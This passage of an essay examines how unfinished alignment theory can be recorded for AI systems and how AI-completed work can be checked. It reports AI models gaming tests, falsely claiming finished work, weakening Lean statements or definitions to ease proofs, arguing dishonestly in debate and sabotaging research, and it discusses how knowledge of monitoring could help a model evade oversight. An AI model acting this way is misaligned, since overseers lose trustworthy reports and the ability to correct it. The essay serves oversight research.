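A blueprint works best when people already know how the proof goes. In alignment theory, they may still be changing the definitions and may not know whether the main claim is true. A usable record would have to include:

- each definition, with its version and the reason for the last change
- each claim, with the definitions, assumptions and other claims it depends on
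- how confident the author is in each claim, and why
- failed attempts, with the point at which they failed
- test cases that any answer has to get right
- a criterion of success

Here is a typical paragraph of informal theory:

> An AI that is unsure what people want is safe to correct. It should let them switch it off, because if they try to, it was probably about to do something bad.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this idea in 2016 as the "off-switch game". In a simplified version, an agent that wants to help people can act at once, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. The action helps by 10 units with probability p, which is more than one half, and otherwise harms by 10. The person makes the wrong decision with probability e. The expected values are

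Acting at once: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

Waiting: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Waiting is better when e < 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. A record of the paragraph could then look like this, with an invented confidence level:

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Definition, version 2 | A correctable agent waits for a decision before acting, and stops if the person says so. Version 1 left out stopping, so an agent that asked and then ignored the answer would have qualified. |
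| Assumption A | The person's error rate e is the same for good and bad actions, and the agent can't affect it. |
| Assumption B | The agent's estimate of p is accurate. |
| Claim 1 | Waiting is better than acting exactly when e < 1 − p. Depends on A and B. Proved. |
| Claim 2 | Advanced AI systems will stay unsure enough to wait. Depends on claim 1 and on how developers train them. Unproved, 20% confidence, because systems become surer as they learn. |
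| Failed attempt | "Any uncertainty is enough." If p = 0.99 and e = 0.05, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 9.4. |
| Test cases | An answer must reject an agent that disables its off switch, and one that tricks people into approving. |
| Success | A change to the agent's goals that makes it wait even if p = 0.99 and e = 0.05, passes the test cases, and still lets it act once a person approves. |

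The failed attempt shows that a confident agent may override people who make occasional mistakes, so the original paragraph's argument for safety is less general than it sounds. The dependencies show what to recheck when something changes. For example, if someone drops assumption A because an agent could talk people into approving a harmful action, both claims need rechecking, but the definition can stay.

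The test cases also rule out the simple solution of a large penalty for acting without approval. The penalty would make the agent wait, but the agent might then gain by misleading the person. Without a test case for this, an AI system could propose the penalty and reasonably report success.

### Is there evidence that such records help?

There is very little evidence on how to write alignment research for AI systems to use. Anthropic's agents did better on Fermat's Last Theorem when given a dependency graph, and on sycophancy when given a literature survey, but the first wasn't a controlled comparison and the second was a single run. A long list of specific ideas made Wen and colleagues' agents perform worse.

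No published experiment seems to have given AI systems the same alignment theory in different forms and compared the results. Researchers could do this fairly easily with a conjecture that people settled after a model's training cutoff, such as the one about natural latents. One group of agents would get the original posts and comments, a second would get a structured record of the same facts, and a third would get that record without the failed attempts. Researchers could then count how often each group solved the problem and how often it repeated a known mistake.

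### The Alignment Journal

Theorists can publish some of this material in the Alignment Journal, which opened to submissions in 2026 and covers the scientific foundations of alignment. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. They also ask for negative results, including attempts at formalisation "that failed for an articulable reason".

Every paper comes with a review summary, in which a reviewer tells potential readers who should read the paper, what it contributes, what its weaknesses are, and whether any code or data needed to reproduce the work is missing. An AI system could use this summary to decide how far to rely on the paper, which is hard to judge from the authors' own abstract.

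Journals often keep this information private, so a reviewer may spend days on a paper while the public learns only whether it was accepted. In its plans for the Alignment Journal, the team expected to pay most reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, plus a bonus for writing the summary. The team had tried the summaries at the 2025 ODYSSEY conference and found very little conflict between authors and reviewers, though it had worried about disputes. The journal has started listing papers under review, but it is too early to judge the results.

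The journal will fill only part of the gap. It plans to publish review summaries only for papers it accepts, so the objections that lead it to reject a paper may stay private. Each published article is also a permanent version, which makes it easy to cite but poorly suited to a definition that changes every few months. And the journal rejects research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so most lists of questions will have to be published elsewhere.

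### Do capable models need tidy records?

AI can already use research that people wrote for each other, as the formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and 24-dimensional sphere packing show. A capable model could probably also turn a long comment thread into a table like the one above in a few minutes. Theorists should therefore spend little time on formatting.

A model can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. If a theorist explained only in conversation why they rejected the first version of a definition, the model has to rediscover the reason or guess it. A rough note such as "tried this, fails if the agent can persuade people" may be more useful than a well-organised summary of published work.

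Tidying can also hide confusion. Someone who fills in "correctable" and "70% confidence" may make an idea look ready for a proof even though two colleagues would disagree about what it means. An AI system might then prove theorems about the wrong definition instead of questioning it. It would be safer to keep the original paragraph in the record and to let researchers note in an entry that nobody has a satisfactory definition yet.

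### Can writing about misaligned AI make AI misaligned?

Alex Turner (2025) warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that training a model to predict texts about AI with bad goals may make it more likely to adopt such goals. Alignment researchers write many of those texts. For this reason, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, written after an Anthropic experiment in early 2025, suggests that researchers consider not publishing their threat models.

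In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about Claude. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, or gaming its instructions for a high score, and the other said it never did this. Neither set included demonstrations of reward hacking. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. Realistic post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, removed nearly all the increase in the most harmful behaviour, though some milder effects remained.

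Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what they read about AI. For two of the models, invented stories in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice made up about 1% of the training text. The models then had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Some resembled the stories, while others came from textbooks and had no matching stories. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before post-training:

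| What the model read about AI | Scenarios like the stories | Textbook scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories of aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and most of it remained after post-training. A post-trained model told to be helpful, honest and harmless chose misaligned actions 9% of the time if it had been trained on these stories and 34% if it had been trained only on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI also did better after post-training than the one trained only on ordinary text.

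These models were small, and multiple-choice questions are an easy test. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported results for a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. OpenAI trained the model on 230,000 of the same stories, then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The stories still made some difference on similar multiple-choice questions. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, whether it had been trained on stories about aligned AI, misaligned AI or neither made no significant difference on average.

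*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily later training overrides such texts. Models chose trading ships, either by the rules of an invented charter or for the highest profit. One model of about 110 billion parameters first read 190 million tokens about the charter, as much text as 45,000 notes of 3,000 words each. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the training examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%.

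That suggests one theorist's paper about deceptive AI is unlikely to change a model's behaviour much. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, similarly argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining text has less influence on alignment than later training. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Tice and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with a model's size. But AI systems can't continue theoretical work that is withheld from them. A worried developer could leave the text out of the training data and still supply it in a prompt to a system doing alignment research.

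A better reason for secrecy is that some details could help a model evade oversight. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the model that had switched to pursuing profit could still recite the charter and said it preferred following rules, so what it had learned from the documents lasted even when its behaviour changed. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning could help it work out when they are watching. A theorist with a new test for deception could therefore publish the definition and keep the test questions private.

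## How far can AI-completed alignment theory be checked?

Imagine that an AI system picks up a theorist's unfinished work and returns a theorem: any AI trained by a certain method will be honest. Before a developer relies on it, someone has to answer three questions:

- Is the proof valid?
- Does the formal statement mean what the theorist intended?
- Do its assumptions hold for real AI systems?

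A proof assistant such as Lean can check only whether the proof is valid, so people have to answer the other two questions without it.

### What Lean settles

*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, shows why a formal check is useful. Several AI reviews missed gaps in the paper's proofs. Its author then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write the proofs in Lean. The model worked for eight days, and on the second day the translation exposed gaps in two of the cases. The model then repaired them.

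A later comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid given those hypotheses, but the theorem it proved was weaker than the one in the paper.

People also have to watch for cheating. Lean lets a writer put "sorry" in place of a proof, or add an axiom that assumes the hard part. An AI system could also change a definition elsewhere in the file, so that the theorem looks the same but is easier to prove. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Google DeepMind's collection of open problems guards against this by allowing only Lean's three standard axioms and using separate programs to look for changes to the statement.

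### Proofs of the wrong statement

In November 2025 Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124, which appeared to settle a question that had been open for about 30 years. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), Kevin Buzzard wanted someone to confirm the Lean statement before people got excited. Thomas Bloom then explained that Aristotle had proved the easier of Erdős's two versions, which came from two obscure 1997 collections. The proof didn't seem to help with the harder version, which came from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three colleagues.

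Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key condition, and that without it the answer follows from a known result. The Lean statement also included an extra condition by mistake, but the proof did not depend on it. The proof was valid, but Erdős may not have meant to pose the version of the problem it solved.

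*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent first solved a version of a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list about functions with real values. Green then told the team that he had meant complex values. The agent couldn't settle that version immediately, but numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it worked. The team could correct the problem because Green was able to tell them what he meant. A theorist who leaves a question for AI to pick up years later should write down the intended meaning.

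Mismatches like these are common. DeepMind's agent Aletheia attempted 700 of Erdős's questions, and people could clearly mark 200 of its answers right or wrong. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 of the 200 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms, because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions from Bloom's website. The answers were in ordinary language, but a Lean proof based on the same misreading would have been just as useless.

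Stating a problem in Lean removes the ambiguity but introduces new ways to get it wrong. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 faulty statements. Nearly half misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition, and about a third came from details of how Lean handles mathematical objects. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those beyond its highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

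An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that didn't match their source. Seven were still at least as hard as the intended problem, and four were impossible to prove. The other three are more worrying because they were weaker than intended, so an AI system could prove them and seem to have solved the intended problem.

Alignment theorists can probably expect more of these mistakes. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of conjectures about integer sequences, describes such conjectures as relatively safe because they mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations. The risk is higher for objects that rest on long chains of definitions. A theorem about a correctable agent might need definitions of an agent, its environment and a person's decision, among other things. If it needs 20 definitions, and each has an independent 3% chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at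 least one mistake is about 46%.

AI systems don't reliably catch these mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory in which three false statements survived several rounds of checking by AI. The AI agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. Repeated failure is at least a warning, but there is no such warning when a statement is wrong because it is too easy, since the proof succeeds.

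Test cases help catch formal statements that are too easy to prove. Tsoukalas and colleagues required their agent to prove that each formalised integer sequence began with the right numbers before attempting a conjecture about it. A theorist could similarly ask for a proof that at least one agent meets the formal definition of "correctable".

It is also safer to settle the formal statement before the solver starts. For *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), people gave an AI system an informal description of the conjecture and told it to write both the Lean statement and the proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof instead used a statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only minor technical changes.

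### When training misses the equilibrium

A valid proof of exactly the right statement can still depend on assumptions that real systems don't meet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) provides an example in the UK AISI team's argument for trusting a debate-trained research assistant. Even if theorists prove that the debaters are nearly always right at equilibrium, someone still has to show that training reaches that equilibrium.

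Here is a much simpler game with invented numbers. Alice argues for an answer, and Bob can challenge it in an easy way or a thorough way. The table shows how often Alice wins:

| | Easy challenge | Thorough challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice is honest | 60% | 60% |
| Alice lies | 90% | 10% |

If Alice lies, Bob does best with the thorough challenge, and then Alice would do better by being honest. So Alice is honest in every equilibrium, and Lean could confirm that. But if Bob never tries the thorough challenge during training, Alice learns to lie and wins 90% of the time. Both debaters' scores then level off, just as they would if training had reached an equilibrium.

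Bob might miss the thorough challenge by accident or avoid it on purpose. As one test, Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping Alice's strategy fixed and training Bob further. If Bob then found the challenge, Alice's success rate would drop from 90% to 10%, exposing the problem. If the rate stayed at 90%, that would be some evidence that training had worked, but Bob might have missed the challenge again.

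Other assumptions concern the debate itself. For instance, a debater might use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice.

### Starting with what people can check

AI could help people develop better ways to test such assumptions. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), proposes roughly this order:

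1. Automate the alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods.
2. Have AI do a huge amount of it, including research on how to judge AI's work.
3. Use the improved methods to automate conceptual research, such as formalising what an agent is or deciding on an overall safety strategy.

The goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith thinks such an AI is probably much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence and could do most of the remaining work.

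Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people evaluate it, not by the skill it requires. Einstein's work on relativity doesn't count, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A question can therefore stop being conceptual if people find a way to check the answer. When ARC stated its belief about coincidences as an exact conjecture, it turned part of a conceptual question into the kind of work that AI could take on first.

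Research on judging AI's work could use problems whose answers the experimenters already know. For example, physicists who don't specialise in string theory could try to reproduce its recent results with help from an AI that hasn't seen them. Experimenters could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them.

Carlsmith expects safe superintelligence to need conceptual work that nobody can test at the time. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first expert-level AI researchers without major advances of that kind, just as they might build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves. He accepts that the case for trusting these AIs would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one judgment about risk. He doesn't rule out that people will need major conceptual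 advances first.

The plan depends more on human theory than the comparison with physics suggests. A physicist can often test an AI's answer in a laboratory, but conceptual research is by definition the part of alignment that can't be tested this way. People may not have to finish much theory themselves, but they still need standards for judging the AI's version, such as test cases that any definition has to pass. They also need examples of good and bad conceptual work for training and testing AI. Carlsmith himself warns that alignment is a young field with few examples and few experts to give feedback.

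### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even the research Carlsmith would automate first contains many judgments that are hard to check. An AI system testing another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the tests and how to interpret the results. A reviewer can rerun the code and still not know whether the tests covered what matters.

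Even if AIs doing alignment research are not trying to sabotage it, their mistakes may be harder to catch than people's. One reason is that developers train AI on human approval. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of arithmetic mistakes but only 10% of unjustified assumptions. Training that penalises what they notice will mostly remove the arithmetic mistakes, so most of the remaining errors will be unjustified assumptions.

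AI can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research assistant that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI may use concepts that people can't follow, or produce so much research that people review it too quickly. If AI designs its own measures of alignment, a flaw in one will affect all the later work that relies on it.

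Models from earlier in 2026 misreported their work in ways people could catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that are harder to check.

Lean removes part of this problem for exact theorems. But an AI system rewarded when reviewers approve its definitions may learn to write definitions that only look right.

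### Five checks that fail together

More checks add less protection when their errors are correlated. Suppose a developer has five pieces of evidence that a new model is safe, and each would miss a serious fault 20% of the time:

| How the failures are related | Chance that all five miss the fault |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.2⁵, or about 0.03% |
| 5% chance that a shared assumption is false and all five miss; otherwise independent | About 5% |
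| All five always fail together | 20% |

In the middle row, each piece of evidence still misses the fault 20% of the time overall. It misses about 16% of the time when the shared assumption is true, so the chance that all five miss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16⁵, or about 5%. That is more than 150 times what it would be if the misses were independent. Another 95 studies based on the same assumption would barely reduce this chance, so the volume of AI research may add much less confidence than it seems to.

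Errors in AI research are likely to be linked in many ways. Copies of a model share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and researchers reuse each other's methods. Some links are obvious, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others won't show up even if someone compares every pair of results. For example, suppose tests A and B each miss a fault half the time, independently of each other, and test C misses it exactly when A and B give the same result. Any two of the tests look independent, but all three miss the fault a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent.

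Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have fewer results to check and combine. The developer would score these studies by how well another AI could use them to predict the original conclusions. But if the original studies all relied on a false assumption, the new ones could score well by relying on it too.

### Theory and experiment as two filters

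Resolution hopes to catch more errors by using theory and experiment as separate checks. In the game with Alice and Bob, a proof that Alice is honest at equilibrium would be correct, but an experiment on questions with known answers could still catch her lying. Without the theory, the experimenters might not realise that Bob had missed a better challenge.

If theoretical and experimental checks each miss 20% of wrong results, and they fail independently, only 4% of wrong results pass both. That may still be too many. If AI produces 1,000 wrong results and 50 right ones, and all the right ones pass, about 40 wrong ones pass too, so nearly half of the accepted results would be wrong. If the theorists and experimenters share a faulty definition, their checks no longer fail independently, and as many as 200 wrong results could pass.

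Resolution's founders want to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. They don't expect to prove guarantees for neural networks as developers train them now. They acknowledge that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the safe equilibria. They also doubt whether automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't scheming, because research that relies on judgment will contain some mistakes that are very hard to catch.

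The founders also want to look for obstacles that show alignment is difficult. While people still can't fully check AI's work, it may be more useful for this than for producing guarantees. A mistaken obstacle could make researchers abandon a good idea, which is less dangerous than a company releasing an unsafe system because of a mistaken guarantee.

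## How much theory must people understand to trust what AI completes?

If Lean accepts an AI system's proof, people can trust the proof without understanding it, but they still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they need. That takes theoretical fluency, which means knowing a theory well enough to spot a wrong definition, a hidden assumption or an irrelevant result.

Take the theorem that any AI trained by a certain method will be honest, and suppose it defines an honest system as one that never states anything it believes to be false. A fluent reader could:

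- reject the definition, because a system can mislead people using only true statements
- notice that the proof assumes the trainers always know the right answer
- see that the theorem therefore doesn't cover the questions developers most need help with, which are the ones nobody can answer yet
- redirect the work, for instance to training in which people can check only some of the answers.

For all of this the reader needs only the definitions, the assumptions and the theorem, and can leave the proof to Lean.

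### Research as training for overseers

People usually become fluent in a theory by working on it. Early theoretical work could therefore be useful even if nobody uses its results, because the people who did it would be better at judging AI's version. The redundancy argument doesn't directly apply to this benefit, because even if AI can redo five years of theorems in five weeks, that doesn't give anyone the experience of trying definitions that failed. That experience becomes more valuable as AI produces more answers to judge.

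Ryan Kidd, who has funded AI safety research, made a version of this argument in an online discussion of his grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that supports theoretical work on intelligent systems. He thought agent foundations would be most useful if AI progress stalls long enough for people to design highly reliable agents themselves, or if developers build AI that can do alignment research, halt work on superintelligence, and have the AI work out how to align it. In the second case, existing theory would help people "ground and evaluate AI output".

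Kidd's correspondent thought this was probably the most persuasive argument for agent foundations, but still hesitated to bet on it. The argument depends partly on how much of the remaining work needs new concepts rather than routine use of existing ones, and on how quickly people lose the ability to oversee AI once its concepts go beyond their own. The correspondent thought it would be very hard to be certain about either.

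Invented numbers can illustrate how much the answers matter. Suppose a person catches 90% of serious faults in work whose concepts they know, and each layer of unfamiliar concepts cuts that rate by a fifth. Suppose also that a theorist knows all of the human theory and a newcomer has five layers left to learn.

| How far AI's theory goes | Faults the theorist catches | Faults the newcomer catches |
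| --- | --- | --- |
| No further than the human theory | 90% | 29% |
| Two layers further | 58% | 19% |
| Twenty layers further | 1% | 0.3% |

So fluency in a theory that people have begun helps a great deal if AI mostly fills it in, but hardly at all if AI goes far beyond it. The theorist could understand more of the new work by learning each layer as AI adds it, which would be much easier if AI worked in stages than if it delivered twenty new layers at once.

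### Who understood AI's mathematics in 2026?

Computer scientists have already had to absorb a lot of theory from AI. On October 26, OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a proof in Lean. The hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

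The people who simplified the proof probably relied on what they already knew about 3-SAT, since it seems unlikely that anyone learned enough in those few days. They may have used AI as well. Researchers had proved that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Those claims of hardness have now lost their support, but the work behind them presumably still helped people understand the refutation. If so, it is a good example of theory that rested on a false assumption but still trained people to judge what replaced it.

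In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total weight that connect every point in a network. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. People had looked for such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three as writing that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

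To judge a result like this, a reader needs to know some history. Since the 1990s there have been equally fast algorithms that make random choices, and others that work when all the costs are whole numbers. An AI system that relied on either condition without saying so could have produced a valid proof of a known result. Khanna has worked on algorithms since the 1990s and would presumably have known to check for both. But a good general knowledge of algorithms could have been enough, without earlier research on this exact problem.

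ARC's work on estimators is a closer match for alignment. Working on the problem presumably helped the researchers understand the counterexample from OpenAI's model. They still called the project a strategic mistake, so they evidently didn't think the added understanding was worth a person-year of work.

A direct test would be to plant mistakes in an AI-written theory and give it to three groups: people who had done research on the question, experts in a neighbouring field, and newcomers with an AI tutor. Nobody seems to have run this test.

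Publishing a proof no longer shows that its authors understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors can submit at most five papers, and submissions are public, with authors' names. In November the public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number, so the rules don't seem to have deterred many people.

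A video is a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse it. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for young mathematicians, Etingof (2026) points out that AI can turn a paper into slides for a 12-minute talk. He sets a harder standard by saying that anyone who uses AI's mathematics in a paper should be able to explain all of it on the spot. According to Fortnow, a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them.

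Even that test wouldn't quite suit someone overseeing alignment theory. Explaining a correct proof is easier than noticing that a plausible one answers the wrong question, so a good test would include some bad definitions.

### Could people learn the theory from AI when they need it?

People might be able to skip the years of research and learn a finished theory from AI. The essay *Math after AI* is optimistic about this because undergraduates now learn relativity and quantum mechanics, which took brilliant people centuries to reach, and it predicts that AI will compress its own findings in a similar way. People might not follow every step of a proof, just as they don't check that a program has multiplied two large numbers correctly.

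But people who know arithmetic can still catch some mistakes in a multiplication. They can see at a glance that 4,837 × 2,916 can't end in 5, because 7 × 6 ends in 2. They can also tell when somebody should have added two numbers instead of multiplying them. Overseers would need similar quick checks for a new theory of agency, and they would have to know what the theory is for.

Undergraduates can also rely on their physics textbook being right, but an overseer who learns a theory from the AI system that wrote it has to doubt the theory while learning it. If the system has overlooked an assumption, its explanation will probably leave that assumption out too. Etingof warned in May 2026 that models sometimes base arguments on well-hidden nonsense, such as the assumption that all odd numbers are prime, though he said this was improving. Anyone who saw that particular assumption would recognize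 the mistake, but a hidden assumption about how AI systems learn could look reasonable.

Etingof still thinks AI can teach a great deal. He suggests asking it to explain a difficult proof in more detail, describe the motivation for a concept and set exercises. Having AI work out an example separately from the general case also helps, because the example is easier to check. He objects to having AI solve the exercises, which he compares to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. He thinks people develop the intuition they need for a breakthrough only by struggling with problems themselves.

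Judging someone else's theory may take less intuition than making a breakthrough. But Etingof notes that beginners may be unable to tell which AI-proposed research questions are good, and he tells them to ask an adviser. So a student with a very strong model still depends on someone who has done research.

The blog post *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* quotes Terence Tao on a related concern. Tao argues that pure mathematicians pose problems mostly because human attempts to solve them develop the field, not because they badly need the answers. If AI solves a problem too early and without showing how it got there, mathematics as a whole may end up worse off.

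Alignment researchers do need the answers, possibly soon, so they would lose much more by keeping AI away from a problem. A compromise that causes little delay is for a theorist to spend a few days on a question before reading AI's solution. Etingof similarly recommends that beginners try a problem first and then ask for hints.

There may not be time for much more than that. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, the head of ARC put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. A doctoral student who started today would still be taking courses then. In that case, only people who are already fluent, or nearly so, would be ready to judge AI's theory, and anyone else would have to learn very quickly from AI.

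### Could AI systems check one another?

If too few people can judge the theory AI produces, other AI systems might do some of the judging. Experiments with human debaters give some reason to hope this could work. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes judges who answered questions about a story they hadn't read. They did significantly better when two skilled debaters argued for opposite answers than with a single adviser. But this was only one kind of task, and a debater who has the story can usually find the passage that settles a question.

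Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, ran into trouble with harder questions. Geoffrey Irving, who had hired her at OpenAI and is now Resolution's chief scientist, described her experiments on the 80,000 Hours podcast. People debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know them. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and fixed them one at a time, until she reached one she couldn't fix.

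The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate, though the honest one might suspect it was there. The dishonest debater could then tell the judge that the opponent would be able to point to any flaw if there were one. Theorists of debate still have to rule out such obfuscated arguments.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check 20. If the honest debater can't tell which steps to challenge, the judge has a 2% chance of checking the false one. The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because correct ones would lose too.

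Much like Barnes's debaters, the theorist who gave up on Fable's informal proof about natural latents couldn't tell how many flaws were left. Formal proofs avoid this problem because Lean checks all 1,000 steps. Obfuscated arguments are therefore most likely to cause trouble on the questions that people still have to judge, such as whether a definition is right.

Fluency can help people reject a bad argument even when nobody can find the false step. Physicists reject designs for perpetual motion machines without finding the fault, because they know that energy is conserved. Similarly, a theorist who knew that no agent could meet certain conditions could reject any argument that an agent meets them. Alignment theory has few results that strong, and experts can be wrong about what is impossible. Before October, many complexity theorists would probably have dismissed a very fast algorithm for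 3-SAT because it contradicted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Irving says there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and thinks any method of scalable oversight could run into them once AI goes beyond what people can reliably judge. The problem may not show up in current models because their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of debate, whereas people can go back and forth over dozens of points.

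He also gives an example from the board game Go. A program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns bad habits that succeed against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. An AI system trained to satisfy an AI checker that never improves might similarly learn what gets past the checker. The same could happen with a human overseer who stops learning.

Early tests of debate on alignment research are not encouraging. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate was little or no better than a single AI judge at spotting sabotaged safety research. Etingof says that agreement between two or three models is weak evidence that a proof is correct. A better debate protocol would still need people. Buhl and colleagues list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

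Researchers disagree about whether people can solve problems like these at all. In August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at ILIAD III, a conference attended by alignment researchers. Yudkowsky began by saying he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions and anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

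Irving doesn't think the problem is nearly solved, though. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for superintelligent systems. Yudkowsky has elsewhere asked for a simple principle by which such plans would avoid "garbage in, garbage out", instead of a large diagram whose mistakes are hard to spot.

If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, a few fluent theorists probably can't make AI's work on alignment trustworthy. They might still show that a particular theory isn't good enough, but that would help only if companies or governments listened. If Irving is right, those theorists could also help find a method that works.

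### Will there be enough fluent people?

Alignment theorists need much of the same training as mathematicians, and many young mathematicians are thinking about leaving research. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of results on October 6.

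The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to respond. Its organisers describe it as an informal temperature check. The comments include some reasons for the worry. One person feared that getting a job would soon require writing dozens of papers without fully understanding them. Another pointed out that a university administrator could pay for a professor's AI use for a twentieth of what a postdoc costs.

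A third believed the human role was shifting from solving problems to explaining the solutions. Brandenberger and colleagues call this "proof digestion", meaning everything between formally checking a proof and the community understanding it deeply, including talks, surveys and textbooks. People overseeing alignment theory would do similar work, with the added difficulty that the theorem might be the wrong one.

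Alignment could gain from the upheaval in mathematics. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety. Roughly 186 respondents had become less likely to stay in mathematics, and if even five of them moved into foundational alignment theory, it would help, because so few people work on it. They would still have to learn the subject, and AI is taking over many of the small problems that beginners used to learn from. Avigad urges mathematicians to make sure that students who use AI still acquire the core intuitions of their subject.

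Another respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. The calculation wouldn't be hard for AI, but the respondent learned a lot from it and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Alignment theorists could likewise give newcomers some problems that AI can already solve. Failed proofs would also make good exercises. A trainee who found the fatal flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof without looking up the answer would have shown much of the skill an overseer needs.

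Organisations may be tempted to spend less on training people who can judge AI's results. Irving says Resolution wants a full-sized team of people in each of its research areas, but is betting more on automation than his team at UK AISI, which concentrated on building up the field. That is reasonable for one organisation, since AI can now do much of the proving. But if every organisation did the same, each would be relying on others to train the people who can judge the results.

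## Who will decide which problems automated researchers work on?

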